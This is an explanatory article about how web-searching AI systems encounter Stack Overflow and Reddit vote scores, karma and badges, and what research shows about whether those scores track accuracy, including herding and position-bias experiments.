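# Should AI Systems That Search the Web Trust Karma, Badges and Peer Ratings?

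## What are reputation scores, and how do they reach an AI that searches the web?

A reputation score is a number or mark that an online community gives a post or a person based on its members' reactions. Upvotes on Reddit, points and badges on Stack Overflow, and stars on a shopping site are all reputation scores. Communities built them for human readers, to sort long pages and to thank people who write without pay. AI systems that search the web before answering now encounter them too. A language model that fetches a forum page may receive the votes along with the text, and may treat them as a sign that the text is right.

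A programmer might ask such a system how to stop a Java program from rejecting a server's security certificate. The search turns up a forum thread with two conflicting answers. One, with 900 upvotes, is to switch off the certificate check. The other, with 4 upvotes, is a longer set of steps for installing the missing certificate and leaving the check on. Either will remove the error message, but the programmer can't follow both, so the model has to choose. A model with a good knowledge of certificates can ignore the votes, but when the question is about a software library released last month, it may have little else to base its choice on.

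Nine hundred clicks are surely evidence of something, but what they show depends on who clicked and what the site asked them to click for.

### Who confers a score, and for what

A post score is usually the number of upvotes on a single post or comment minus the number of downvotes. Readers rarely have to give a reason for their votes. Author reputation belongs to a person, and the site's software calculates it by adding up the reactions to everything that person has posted. Someone who earned 50,000 points by answering questions about databases therefore still has all of them when posting in a thread about encryption.

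Peer ratings, such as the stars that buyers give a seller, usually appear as an average on a fixed scale. A vote total grows with the audience, so an answer that 100,000 people have read can reach 900 even if fewer than 1% of them vote. An average does not grow this way, but five friendly raters are enough to produce a perfect one.

Sites award badges to people who meet a written rule. Some badges only repeat information already in the votes. Stack Overflow (2026) explained in its March 2026 update that the Populist badge goes to whoever wrote a question's highest-scoring answer, if that answer has more than double the score of an accepted answer whose own score is above 10. Twenty-one people earned it that February. A model that counted both the badge and the votes in the writer's favour would count the same votes twice. Other badges add new information, such as those the site gives to people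 whose entries win or pass its coding challenges.

### Points on Stack Overflow, karma on Reddit

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, opened in 2008. An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points. An upvote on a question also earned 10 at first, but Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) cut this to 5 on the ground that answers have more intrinsic value than questions. Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019) restored it to 10. Both changes applied retroactively, and the company expected the second to raise the reputation of about 2.4 million people. The remaining values are in the table for Stack Internal, the company's product for private organisations: 15 points when the asker accepts an answer, 2 points lost for a downvote, and a maximum of 200 points a day from votes.

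Stack Overflow users gain privileges as they earn points. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists the thresholds of that time: 15 points to vote a post up, 125 to vote one down, and 20,000 to become a "trusted user" who can edit or delete other people's posts. In the autumn of 2025, the site introduced "free votes" for people who have not yet earned the points to vote (Stack Overflow, 2025). According to Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025), the old thresholds had helped against spam but now worked against a more open site. An old answer's 900 upvotes may therefore include votes from people who had contributed something first and votes from people who had just signed up.

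The person who asked the question can also give one answer a tick, called the accepted mark. It reflects the judgment of one person who came to the site without knowing the answer, but who may be the only reader to have tried the advice on the actual problem. The mark also suits some questions better than others. Since February 19, 2026, Stack Overflow has let all users post open-ended questions that ask for opinions and experience, and an upvote on those can just mean "I prefer this too".

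Stack Overflow's reputation scores may not have been meant to measure accuracy. In *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), published on his blog Joel on Software, the site's co-founder Joel Spolsky describes reputation as a way to recognise contributors as human beings and to thank them. Outsiders have used scores differently. *Stack Overflow*, a methodological note from the OECD's policy observatory, OECD.AI, ranks the quality of questions and answers by their scores.

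Reddit consists of many thousands of discussion communities, called subreddits. Members vote posts and comments up or down, and the site shows the resulting score. *What Is Reddit?* explains that age also affects ranking, so a post with a score of 8 from 30 minutes ago appears above one with the same score from an hour ago. Karma is the author's running total. Android Authority says that it only roughly reflects upvotes and that awards between users also count towards it.

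Subreddits use karma mostly to screen accounts. Many turn away accounts that are too new or have too little karma, because spammers' accounts tend to have both traits. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Reddit wants communities to depend less on karma and account age as its automatic detection improves. Passing a karma threshold suggests that an account probably doesn't belong to a spammer, which is a far weaker claim than that its owner knows about certificates.

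### From a question to an answer

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that fetches documents, often from the live web, and answers with their text in view. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of documents.
3. Software picks the documents, or the passages within them, that best match the question. It often does so by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
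4. The software puts those passages into the model's prompt next to the question. It may add metadata, meaning facts about the document such as its title, date or author. SJSU Library's *How It Works* describes this for a university library's research assistant, which combines abstracts and metadata with the student's query before the model sees any of it.
5. The model writes an answer, usually with links.

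Stack Overflow runs such a system, called AI Assist, on its own archive. Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* (2025) describes how the system searches the company's sites and then reorders the results with a second program, called a re-ranker. A language model then acts as an "answer auditor", which checks the top community answers for completeness and adds its own knowledge where needed. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model answers alone. By March 2026 the company had moved AI Assist to an "agentic" design, which generally means the model itself decides what to search for and when to search again.

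### Four places where a score can enter

The first is the ranking of results. Claude Marketplaces, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, lists a third-party tool that lets an agent search Stack Overflow and its sister sites. The agent can set a minimum score for questions and limit how many answers it gets from each thread, with the accepted answer first. If the asker in the certificate thread accepted the 900-vote answer and the agent requested only one answer, it will not see any disagreement. It is unclear whether votes affect the order of results in AI Assist, because Stack Overflow (2025) describes tuning its search relevance and re-ranker for accuracy but does not name the inputs.

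Scores can also affect which passages an AI keeps. The best-documented case is StackRAG, a research tool built on GPT-4 and described in *StackRAG Agent* (Abrahamyan and Fard, 2024). It searches Stack Overflow and keeps the 50 questions whose wording best fits the user's. Questions with an accepted answer go forward as possible evidence, while the rest can appear only as links at the end of the reply. From each thread with an accepted answer, the tool stores that answer and two unaccepted ones, chosen by score and recency. The remaining steps do not use reputation. The tool narrows the field to 15 question-answer pairs by similarity and variety, has GPT grade each from 1 to 5 for usefulness, and keeps the best three.

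A thread full of good answers contributes no evidence if the asker never came back to tick one as accepted. In a thread with half a dozen answers, the one with 4 upvotes will probably be dropped before any language model compares it with the one that has 900.

We can't tell from the evaluation whether the accepted-answer filter helps. Three developers graded answers to three questions, and StackRAG averaged 4.66 out of 5 for correctness against 4.22 for plain GPT-4. With nine grades per system, the gap is four points in total. Abrahamyan and Fard also did not test a version without the filter, so any gain could come from retrieval alone.

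Scores also reach the model in the text it reads. StackRAG's final prompt includes an instruction to indicate whether the answer the model used was an accepted one, so the user learns this too. Glama, another directory of AI tools, lists a search tool that returns each question with its score, view count and accepted status. The tool on Claude Marketplaces can also look up a user's reputation and badge counts. Here the model reads "900" and "4" as plain text. No code sets how much they should count, so their weight depends on the model's training and instructions.

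A model can also read scores by loading the web page, though Reddit is restricting this. Hutchinson reported in August 2026 that the site was hiding more of its content from visitors without an account to protect itself from scrapers. By late October, it had decided to make people log in, with the first tests outside the United States, according to *Reddit will force users to log in as AI is killing search* (Bell, 2026). An AI company that licenses Reddit's content can still get it through its contract. Others may have only copies and search snippets, where the score may be missing or months old.

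The last entry point, training data, comes long before anyone asks a question. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described how they built WebText, the training set for the language model GPT-2. They wanted web pages that people had already filtered, so they collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which here means the post's score and not the author's total. This gave them about 8 million documents. They took the threshold as a rough sign that other users had found the link interesting, educational or just funny, and did not present it as a test of truth.

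Votes can also shape a model's preferences more directly. For *StackLLaMA* (2023), Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, turned votes on Stack Exchange answers into training labels. Each label was the base-2 logarithm of one plus the answer's upvotes, rounded, with 1 added if the asker had accepted the answer. The certificate answers would get 10 and 2. The team then trained a reward model, a program that grades another model's outputs, to score the higher-labelled answer in each pair above the lower one. If the asker had accepted the 4-vote answer, its label would rise to 3, and the reward model would still be trained to prefer the other answer.

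Stack Overflow now sells more than 58 million questions and answers as training data, which it advertises as including "feedback signals from users and moderators". OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024) announced a deal that also brings the site's content into ChatGPT's answers. A model trained on such data may favour the kind of answer that wins votes, and removing the scores from its prompt will not undo that.

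### What a score is worth as evidence

A credibility signal is anything besides a claim's content that people or machines take as evidence of whether the claim is true, such as a doctor's letterhead or an upvote count. The standard measure of a signal's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the signal appears with a true claim divided by the probability that it appears with a false one. If the ratio is 1, the signal is not evidence either way. Multiplying the ratio by the odds that the claim was true before you saw the signal gives the odds after you saw it.

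We can try this on real counts from Fischer and colleagues, who labelled 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code, 785 of them as secure and 644 as insecure. Code that switches off certificate checks, like the 900-vote answer above, counted as insecure. Here "secure" stands in for "true". The accepted mark appeared on 297 of the secure answers (37.8 percent) and 239 of the insecure ones (37.1 percent). The likelihood ratio is 37.8 divided by 37.1, or about 1.02. A reader should therefore have put the chance that an answer was secure at 54.9 percent before looking for the mark and 55.4 percent after finding it.

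If the mark had appeared on 60 percent of the secure answers and 20 percent of the insecure ones, the ratio would have been 3, and the same reader could have become 79 percent confident that a marked answer was secure. The ratio could be that high on other subjects. Security is a hard case for this kind of feedback because insecure code usually works when the asker tests it.

Calibration is agreement between the trust placed in a signal and how often the signal is right. Only 55 percent of these posts were secure, so a model that was 80 percent confident in accepted answers would have been badly miscalibrated on them. Confidence of 55 percent would have been well calibrated, but the tick would then have given the model almost no information about whether an answer was secure.

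## Do higher scores go with more accurate content?

Higher-scored security advice on Stack Overflow is not more accurate. Higher-scored general explanations on Reddit seem to be slightly more accurate, since experts comparing two answers pick the one with more upvotes somewhat more often than they would by chance. Crowds judge accuracy best when researchers recruit them and ask directly whether something is accurate. Their average rating of a news story then comes close to the verdict of professional fact-checkers.

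These statements rest on few studies. To test whether a score reflects accuracy, researchers have to check the content without relying on votes, which usually means having people who know the subject read hundreds of posts. Much of the research on question-and-answer sites skips this check and defines a good answer as one that users voted up or the asker marked as accepted.

### Votes and marks on security answers

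The likelihood ratio of 1.02 for accepted answers comes from the most thorough check. Fischer and colleagues began with 25,855 pieces of Java code from Stack Overflow that appeared to use a security library. That was too many to read, so they kept only the 8,690 pieces with a near-copy elsewhere on the site and reviewed those by hand. They checked for a list of known mistakes, such as weak encryption keys, outdated hash functions and code that trusts any certificate, and labelled an answer insecure if any piece of its code was insecure. Most of the pieces were unrelated to security, and the rest came from the 1,429 labelled answers. "Secure" here means only that the code made none of the listed mistakes.

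The insecure answers had a mean score of 14, against 5 for the secure ones, but this is not a good reason for a model to prefer answers with fewer votes. A few very popular posts can pull up a mean, so the team also compared how the two groups ranked by score. The p-value was 0.97, about what you would expect if there were no difference. With this many answers, that means a randomly chosen secure answer would outscore a randomly chosen insecure one almost exactly half the time.

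We can calculate likelihood ratios for marks that an answer either has or lacks, such as acceptance, if the marked answers are in the labelled set. All 536 accepted answers are in that set, and about 45 percent of them were insecure, almost the same share as in the whole sample.

The paper gives two conflicting counts of answers by "trusted users", the people with at least 20,000 points. The introduction gives 72 answers, 26 of them insecure (36 percent). The results section gives 208, 71 of them insecure (34 percent, also the figure in the abstract). The larger count comes with a breakdown of the labelled answers by author reputation, so it clearly refers to the labelled set. We have to assume the smaller count does too.

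| Feature of the answer | Secure answers (of 785) | Insecure answers (of 644) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the asker | 297 | 239 | 1.02 |
| Written by a trusted user (count in the introduction) | 46 | 26 | 1.45 |
| Written by a trusted user (count in the results) | 137 | 71 | 1.58 |
| About SSL/TLS | 150 | 355 | 0.35 |

A trusted author raises the chance that an answer is secure from 55 percent to 64 or 66 percent, depending on the count. The signal is probably real but weak. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 2.3 on the smaller count, so chance could explain the difference, and from about 1.2 to 2.1 on the larger one. Both intervals treat the answers as independent, although some people wrote several. Reputation points below 20,000 don't add much. In a random pair of one secure and one insecure answer, the secure answer's author has more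 points about 53 or 54 percent of the time.

The bottom row of the table shows the subject of the question, SSL and TLS, rather than a reputation score. These protocols protect web connections, partly by checking certificates. Only 150 of the 505 answers on this subject were secure, so knowing the subject lowers the estimated chance that an answer is secure from 55 percent to 30. A model can identify the subject from the question alone, and this would be far more informative than the tick or the author's points.

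Many real answers resemble the 900-vote answer to the certificate question. The largest group of copied insecure code in the study consisted of 32 answers that dealt with connection errors by switching off the checks. Askers accepted 13 of them. One answer warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, six had at least one comment about the vulnerability, and the other 25 had no warning. Fischer and colleagues think people voted for such code mainly because it is simple and makes the error go away.

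Experienced users also post insecure code. One Android expert who had posted nine insecure pieces of code had 17,700 points, which put them in the top 2 percent of the site's users. All of those points could have come from answers about Android.

### An Android study with the opposite result

Two years earlier, in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) studied code for Android, Google's phone system, and found that secure answers scored higher on average than insecure ones (4.8 versus 4.4).

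The two studies counted different things. The Android team was studying code that developers copied into apps, so it compared scores only for code that also appeared in apps on Google Play. Fischer and colleagues gave this restriction in 2019 as a reason not to generalise from the comparison. The Android team also used a more lenient standard, labelling code insecure only if it was plainly vulnerable. For example, it accepted the ageing hash function SHA-1, while the later study counted SHA-1 as a mistake when code used it for signatures or login details.

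The disagreement between the two studies may not need much explanation, because both are consistent with scores that have almost nothing to do with security. A gap of 0.4 points is too small to help anyone choose between two answers, and the 9-point gap in the other direction disappears when you compare ranks.

In the Android study, insecure answers that carried a security warning had a higher average score (15.5) than those without one (6.2). (Both figures are above the overall average of 4.4, so the averages must cover different sets of answers.) This is probably because popular answers have more readers, which makes it more likely that someone will notice the problem and comment on it. In that case, the comments contain information that the votes lack, and a search tool that gives a model only the score leaves out the more useful part. Human readers don't always heed the warnings either.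 The insecure snippet that developers copied most often ended up in 180,388 apps, even though commenters had warned against it.

### Ordinary bugs and untidy code

Votes can also miss ordinary faults, which are usually easier to see than security flaws. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (2018), Zhang and colleagues checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts for API misuse, which means calling someone else's code in the wrong way, for instance by opening a file and never closing it. They found a potential violation in 31 percent of the posts, and posts with upvotes were not necessarily more reliable than the rest. A program with this kind of fault may well run correctly the first few times, and most voters probably don't test it further.

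Licorish, Woodford and colleagues (2025), in *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches*, ran three automatic code checkers over 50,717 pieces of Java code from answers to questions asked between 2014 and 2016. They used Kendall's tau, which ranges from -1 to 1, to measure how scores relate to the number of violations the checkers found. A tau of 0 means that the higher-scoring of two pieces of code has more violations as often as it has fewer.

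Higher-scoring answers had slightly fewer readability violations (tau = -0.13) and violations of programming rules (tau = -0.09). Length may explain much of this, because longer code had far more violations (tau was about 0.8) and also scored a little lower. Scores had almost no correlation with performance violations (tau = 0.03) or security violations (tau = -0.01). The accepted mark also had almost no correlation with violations, with tau between -0.01 and 0.02.

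These checkers measure tidiness more than correctness. They flag many things that would never stop a program from working, and they found only 75 security violations in the whole collection. The study is still useful because it's large and covers faults that any experienced programmer could notice while reading. If voters paid much attention to code quality, the effect ought to show up in these numbers.

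### What still holds on newer data

Almost all of these figures describe Stack Overflow before 2019. Because people edit old answers and add new ones, *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six security studies on data from 2022 and 2023. Four gave significantly different results. In the Python study, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1 to 4.9 percent. A model that had learned the old base rate would now greatly overestimate how often Python answers are insecure.

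The original Python study found no significant difference in reputation between people who posted insecure code and people who didn't, and neither did the repeat. Reputation still didn't help to identify insecure answers, even though there were far fewer of them by then.

The evidence on accepted answers is harder to interpret. It comes from DICOS, a tool that looks for insecure C, C++ and Android code. In the original study, DICOS flagged 1.67 percent of accepted answers and 1.99 percent of the others. In the replication, it flagged 7.72 percent of accepted answers and 6.61 percent of the others, but only 11 percent of the posts it flagged were really insecure, down from 91 percent in the original. DICOS also judges code by how people have edited it. If accepted answers attract more edits, DICOS would flag them more often, whether or not they are less secure. The result gives no reason to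 trust the accepted mark, but it's too noisy to be good evidence against it.

The 2019 study of Java security answers was not among the six, so the ratios of 1.02 and 1.45 still describe only posts from 2008 to 2017. There is some reason to think they haven't changed much. The two studies whose results stayed stable both covered misuse of encryption code in Java, and one was the 2017 Android study. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that only specialists can find and repair this kind of mistake. If ordinary readers can't repair it, they probably can't vote against it either.

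### Predicting the tick is a different task

Many studies try to predict which answer will be accepted, but their success doesn't show that the accepted answer is correct. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (Omondiagbe, Licorish and MacDonell, 2019) uses 249,588 answers to find what distinguishes the accepted ones, and states its assumption that the asker's choice is the best answer. On the Java security answers, a program that predicted acceptance perfectly would have a likelihood ratio of 1.02, the same as the acceptance tick itself.

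*The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of voting on the Stack Exchange sites, casts doubt on the idea that the accepted answer is the high-quality one. It also cites earlier work in which the best predictors of the winning answer were its length and the number of competing answers, neither of which has much to do with whether it's true.

Readers may be rewarding qualities they can see without knowing the subject. Fichman compared several question-and-answer sites, grading answers for accuracy, completeness and verifiability. The comparison, summarised in *The Best Answers?* (2012), found significant improvements in completeness and verifiability but none in accuracy. Readers can see that an answer covers every part of their question, or that it links to a source, without knowing whether the source is right.

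Votes reflect expertise to some extent. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) estimated how skilled Stack Overflow users are at different tasks and compared these estimates with the votes they get. A 10 percent rise in someone's skill went with 0.14 percent more upvotes on an answer and a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of being the top answer. If the same relationship holds over a wider range, doubling a person's skill would bring only about 1 percent more votes, so we can't infer much about skill from the votes on any one answer.

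The distinction matters for models that learn from votes, like the reward model in the StackLLaMA project. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) describes a similar model that learned only from Stack Exchange upvotes. It gave human answers to a different, related question higher scores than machine-written answers based on relevant evidence. Votes compare replies within one thread, where nearly every reply addresses the question, so the model probably had few chances to learn that a well-written answer can fail to do so.

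### Experts and Reddit's favourites

Outside programming, the evidence is more favorable to votes. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare pairs of answers from the subreddits r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians. One answer in each pair had a lot of upvotes and the other had fewer. The experts chose the higher-voted answer 62.4 percent of the time, averaged over the fields.

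If neither answer has an advantage at the start, this makes the higher-voted one about 1.7 times as likely as its rival to be the expert's choice. That is better than anything in the Stack Overflow data. The fields differ a lot:

| Field | Experts chose the higher-voted answer |
|---|---|
| History | 80% |
| Biology | 76.7% |
| Chemistry | 70% |
| Economics | 60% |
| Law | 60% |
| Physics | 50% |
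| Technology | 40% |

The individual rows are based on too few pairs to build a system on. There were only 65 pairs in total, with ten in most fields and five in history. The technology figure comes from a single expert, who chose the higher-voted answer four times out of ten. That is consistent with the Stack Overflow results, but it could also be due to chance.

The experts also judged overall quality, and accuracy is only part of that. When they explained their choices in another part of the study, they mentioned factual accuracy most often, but ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor. Reddit voters surely like clear answers too, so some of the 62.4 percent must be agreement about good writing.

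We have no evidence on whether medical advice with more votes is more accurate. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* graded threads from Reddit, Mumsnet and Patient on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Reddit received the most top grades, 33, and the most bottom grades, 7. Across the three forums, eight of the 11 bottom grades went to threads about chickenpox and the other three to threads about HIV and diabetes, so quality depended on the illness as well as the site. These grades don't show whether the better advice had more votes. *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving* reports that there is limited research on the content of r/medical_advice, one of the largest places to ask for medical advice.

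### Crowds that answer a direct question

The best results come from crowds that didn't choose what to vote on. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each rated the accuracy of 20 news articles from only the headline and opening lines. The articles came from a set of 207 that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking, so they were harder to judge than a random sample of news. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles in detail.

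The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers then formed small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When the raters could see who had published the article, the average rating from a crowd of eight correlated with the average fact-checker rating at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 raters the correlation was 0.66, so the crowd agreed with the fact-checkers more than the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

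With 26 raters, the crowd rated a true article higher than an untrue or misleading one 86 percent of the time. This rose to at least 90 percent for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed. The same kind of pairwise comparison gave about 50 percent for votes on Java security answers and 62 percent for upvotes on Reddit. Each figure relies on a different measure of accuracy, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

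The people in this crowd were not experts, so expertise doesn't explain why they did so well. The subject may be part of the reason, since most adults have had more practice with dubious headlines than with encryption. The procedure also differed from ordinary upvoting. The researchers asked about accuracy, while a Reddit upvote can mean that a comment was funny. They also chose the articles at random for each person, so nobody could turn up just to support a favourite, and they didn't show raters a running total, which might have led them to follow earlier votes. Allen and colleagues add that an organised group would find it much harder to infiltrate a crowd recruited this way. Karma and upvotes have none of these safeguards. The study is therefore good evidence for a kind of rating that most websites don't collect.

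Crowds can also rate whole publishers. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked two samples of about 1,000 people how much they trusted 60 news sources. The politically balanced average ratings correlated with fact-checkers' ratings at 0.90, higher than the correlations for single articles.

This works partly because people tend to distrust any publisher they haven't heard of, and most have never heard of the sites that make up stories. When the researchers removed the ratings of people who didn't know a source, the crowd did much worse. A new or specialised outlet with excellent reporting would get a low rating for the same reason. According to MIT News, such ratings are likely to be good for pushing marginal sites down a ranking and less good for finding the best ones. They also apply to the publisher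 rather than the story, so they don't identify the mistakes that a respectable newspaper prints.

### Claims that voters can try for themselves

The certificate example suggests that the value of votes as evidence depends on which claim you want to check. A programmer who pastes in the 900-vote answer finds out within a minute whether the error message has gone, so the votes are decent evidence that the answer removes the error. They are hardly any evidence that it is safe, because insecure code usually passes the same test.

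In a laboratory experiment by Acar and colleagues, which Fischer and colleagues described in 2017, developers who looked things up on Stack Overflow wrote the code that worked best and was the least secure. Those who used Android's official documentation wrote safer code that worked less well. The experiment tested the whole site, not its votes, but the result is what we would expect if the community mostly rewards answers that run. A likelihood ratio for whether the code runs would be more useful to a model than any of the ratios above, but none of these studies calculated one.

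People can test an answer and still miss its errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 participants looked at answers from people and from the ChatGPT of the time. All of them tested some of the code on their own computers, but they recognised the incorrect answers only 60.66 percent of the time. A quick test will catch code that crashes, but it can easily miss code that gives the wrong result for unusual input.

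Votes should be most informative when anyone who tries the advice can quickly see whether it works, as with advice to use a command in the current version of a program, or to restart a frozen phone by holding down two buttons. If the advice is wrong, the next readers to try it will notice, and some will vote it down. Medical advice is rarely this easy to check. Someone whose rash clears up a week after using a cream may upvote the cream, although the rash might have gone anyway.

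Votes can also show what the members of a community like, which is sometimes all a user wants to know. They become misleading when a model treats those members as representative of everyone else. *R/DoctorsUK (Sampling Bias in Action)* compared comments on a subreddit for British doctors with a 2024 ballot on a pay deal in England. Of the 230 comments that took a side, 26 percent favored accepting the deal, compared with 66 percent of the 45,830 doctors who voted in the ballot.

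## What moves votes besides accuracy when nobody cheats?

Even when every voter is sincere, two equally accurate answers can end up with very different scores. Most sites put highly voted answers at the top of the page, where more readers see them and can vote on them. Readers also seem more willing to upvote something that already has an upvote. An answer that gets early upvotes therefore tends to keep gaining more, whether or not it deserves them.

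Ordinary voting data can't easily show whether early votes attract later ones, because a post that starts well may simply be a good post. The most convincing studies give a head start to posts chosen at random.

### A first vote at random

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, looked for herding, which is voting that follows earlier votes instead of the voter's own judgement. They worked on a Reddit-like news site that they can't name for legal reasons. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The three groups should therefore have been equally good on average, and any later difference between them came from that one vote.

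The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untouched one. The upvoted comments ended up scoring 25 percent higher on average. That is only about half a point on a site where the mean score is 1.9, but the effect was not uniformly small. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the upvoted comments were 30 percent more likely to reach a score of 10.

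A first downvote had no lasting effect. It attracted more downvotes, but even more upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the first vote changed both what people thought of a comment and how many of them voted. The team found little sign that an early upvote merely drew in people who upvote everything.

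According to MIT News, herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. Programming sites may therefore have less herding than political forums. But this evidence comes from only one site, and a comment on IT news differs from an answer to a programming question.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) tested the same idea on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, the researchers' program picked the newest post every two minutes and voted it up, down or not at all, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. It recorded the post's score four days later. A second program did the same for comments. The final Reddit scores below leave out the researchers' own votes.

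| First vote | Comments on the news site | Posts on Reddit | Comments on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 25% higher | 11% higher | No clear change |
| Down | No lasting change | 5% lower | 37% lower |

The page layout probably explains much of the disagreement. The news site listed comments by age, so a vote couldn't move them, and the 25 percent is a fairly clean measure of herding. On Reddit, a vote also changes how many people see the post, and Glenski and Weninger think this accounts for most of the 11 percent. In a big thread, one downvote may push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit shows by default, and few people would then see it and be able to upvote it.

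The Reddit percentages are rough because a few huge hits dominate the averages and at least half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less. The effects on posts also held up when the researchers compared ranks, which hits can't distort. Neither team checked whether the comments were true, so these experiments show how much luck can affect a score, but not whether luck favours false claims.

Even when a site uses average ratings instead of totals, the effect of one odd rating fades slowly as others come in. *When Sheep Shop* (2018) compared ratings of the same beer on two websites, where by chance the first rating was very high on one and very low on the other. The next five ratings were about half a standard deviation higher on the site with the high first rating, and the difference lasted until the beer had 20 or more reviews, which many products and small businesses never get.

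### The same songs in eight worlds

An early lead also brings exposure, which brings more votes and then more exposure, a process called cumulative advantage. Measuring how much it matters requires running history several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts found a way to do this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

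In one experiment, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. If downloads depended only on the songs, the songs should have ranked about the same in all eight worlds.

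They didn't. A song's share of the downloads varied more between these worlds than between groups of people who chose without seeing any counts. In all eight worlds the popular songs were also further ahead of the rest. Both effects grew in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the ones in between. ("Best" here means most downloaded by the people who saw no counts, which is a measure of taste.)

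In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts showed visitors a song chart in reverse order, with the least popular songs at the top. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this didn't happen for the market as a whole.

A later analysis by Krumme and colleagues, which Stoddard (2015) describes in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, helps to explain why. The download counts affected which songs people chose to listen to, but not whether they downloaded a song after listening to it. In that case, most of the distortion comes from unequal exposure, which is easier to correct than a change of opinion.

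### First on the page

Until August 2009, Stack Overflow listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest. After that, it listed them in random order. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) compared votes on pairs of tied answers before and after the change. Voters were up to 30 percent more likely to choose the older answer when it always came first than when the order was random.

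With 15 answers on the page, the older answer in a tied pair received about 45 percent of the pair's votes when it was on top and 35 percent under random order. The comparison understates the effect of position, because random order still put the older answer first half the time. It must have received about 25 percent when it was underneath, so moving up one place nearly doubled its share of the votes, with the text and the score unchanged.

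The same team also asked paid workers to pick the most correct answer to questions about English usage. Some workers saw the answers listed from highest to lowest score, but the scores were random numbers. These workers still favoured the top answers. With two answers, they chose the top one almost exactly as often as real voters did on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites, where the order is supposed to reflect quality. With eight answers, real voters favoured the top one more strongly than the workers did, so quality may also influence real votes.

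In contrast, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* that neither an answer's position nor its displayed score significantly affected how helpful people thought it was. They showed 91 people three answers to each of three Python questions and told them to read and rate every answer, whereas an ordinary visitor stops at the first answer that looks good enough. If position matters mainly because it affects which answers people read, it should stop mattering when they have to read them all. This small study fits that explanation.

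Timing can determine an article's starting position. Stoddard compared articles on Hacker News, a technology news site, that had entered its main ranking with exactly three upvotes and within 30 minutes of submission. They started on the first or second page depending on how strong the competition was at that moment. The median final score was 35 for those that started on the first page and 5 for those on the second.

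### Two equally good comments

Suppose two people post the same correct advice about installing a missing certificate, in different words, one at nine o'clock and the other at ten. Exactly 5 percent of each comment's readers will upvote it, and nobody downvotes.

By ten o'clock, 200 people have read the first comment and it has 10 points. The second comment starts with none, so the site puts it underneath. Over the next week, another 4,000 people open the thread and read the first comment, but only 1,000 of them read the second. The first gains 200 points, for a total of 210, and the second gains 50.

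A model might treat scores of 210 and 50 as evidence that the community strongly prefers the first comment, even though readers liked the two equally. The second couldn't catch up because the people whose votes it needed weren't scrolling that far. An AI search tool that favours early comments would add to the first comment's advantage.

### Length, polish and the accepted mark

Voters also respond to features they can see at a glance. In the study by Figl and colleagues, people found code more helpful when it contained explanatory comments, even though all the code for a given question did much the same job. Experienced programmers gave code with blocks of comments an average of 5.48 out of 7, against 4.39 for code without any. Comments make code easier to use, but commented code is not necessarily correct. The paper also cites earlier research in which politeness affected which answer people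 chose.

*The Myopia of Crowds* analysed votes in 250 Stack Exchange communities and found that an answer's place on the page and its share of all the words in the thread best predicted whether it would get the next vote. Its actual word count had a slightly negative effect, and the answerer's reputation hardly mattered. Voters seem to favour the answer that takes up the most room in the thread, rather than long answers as such.

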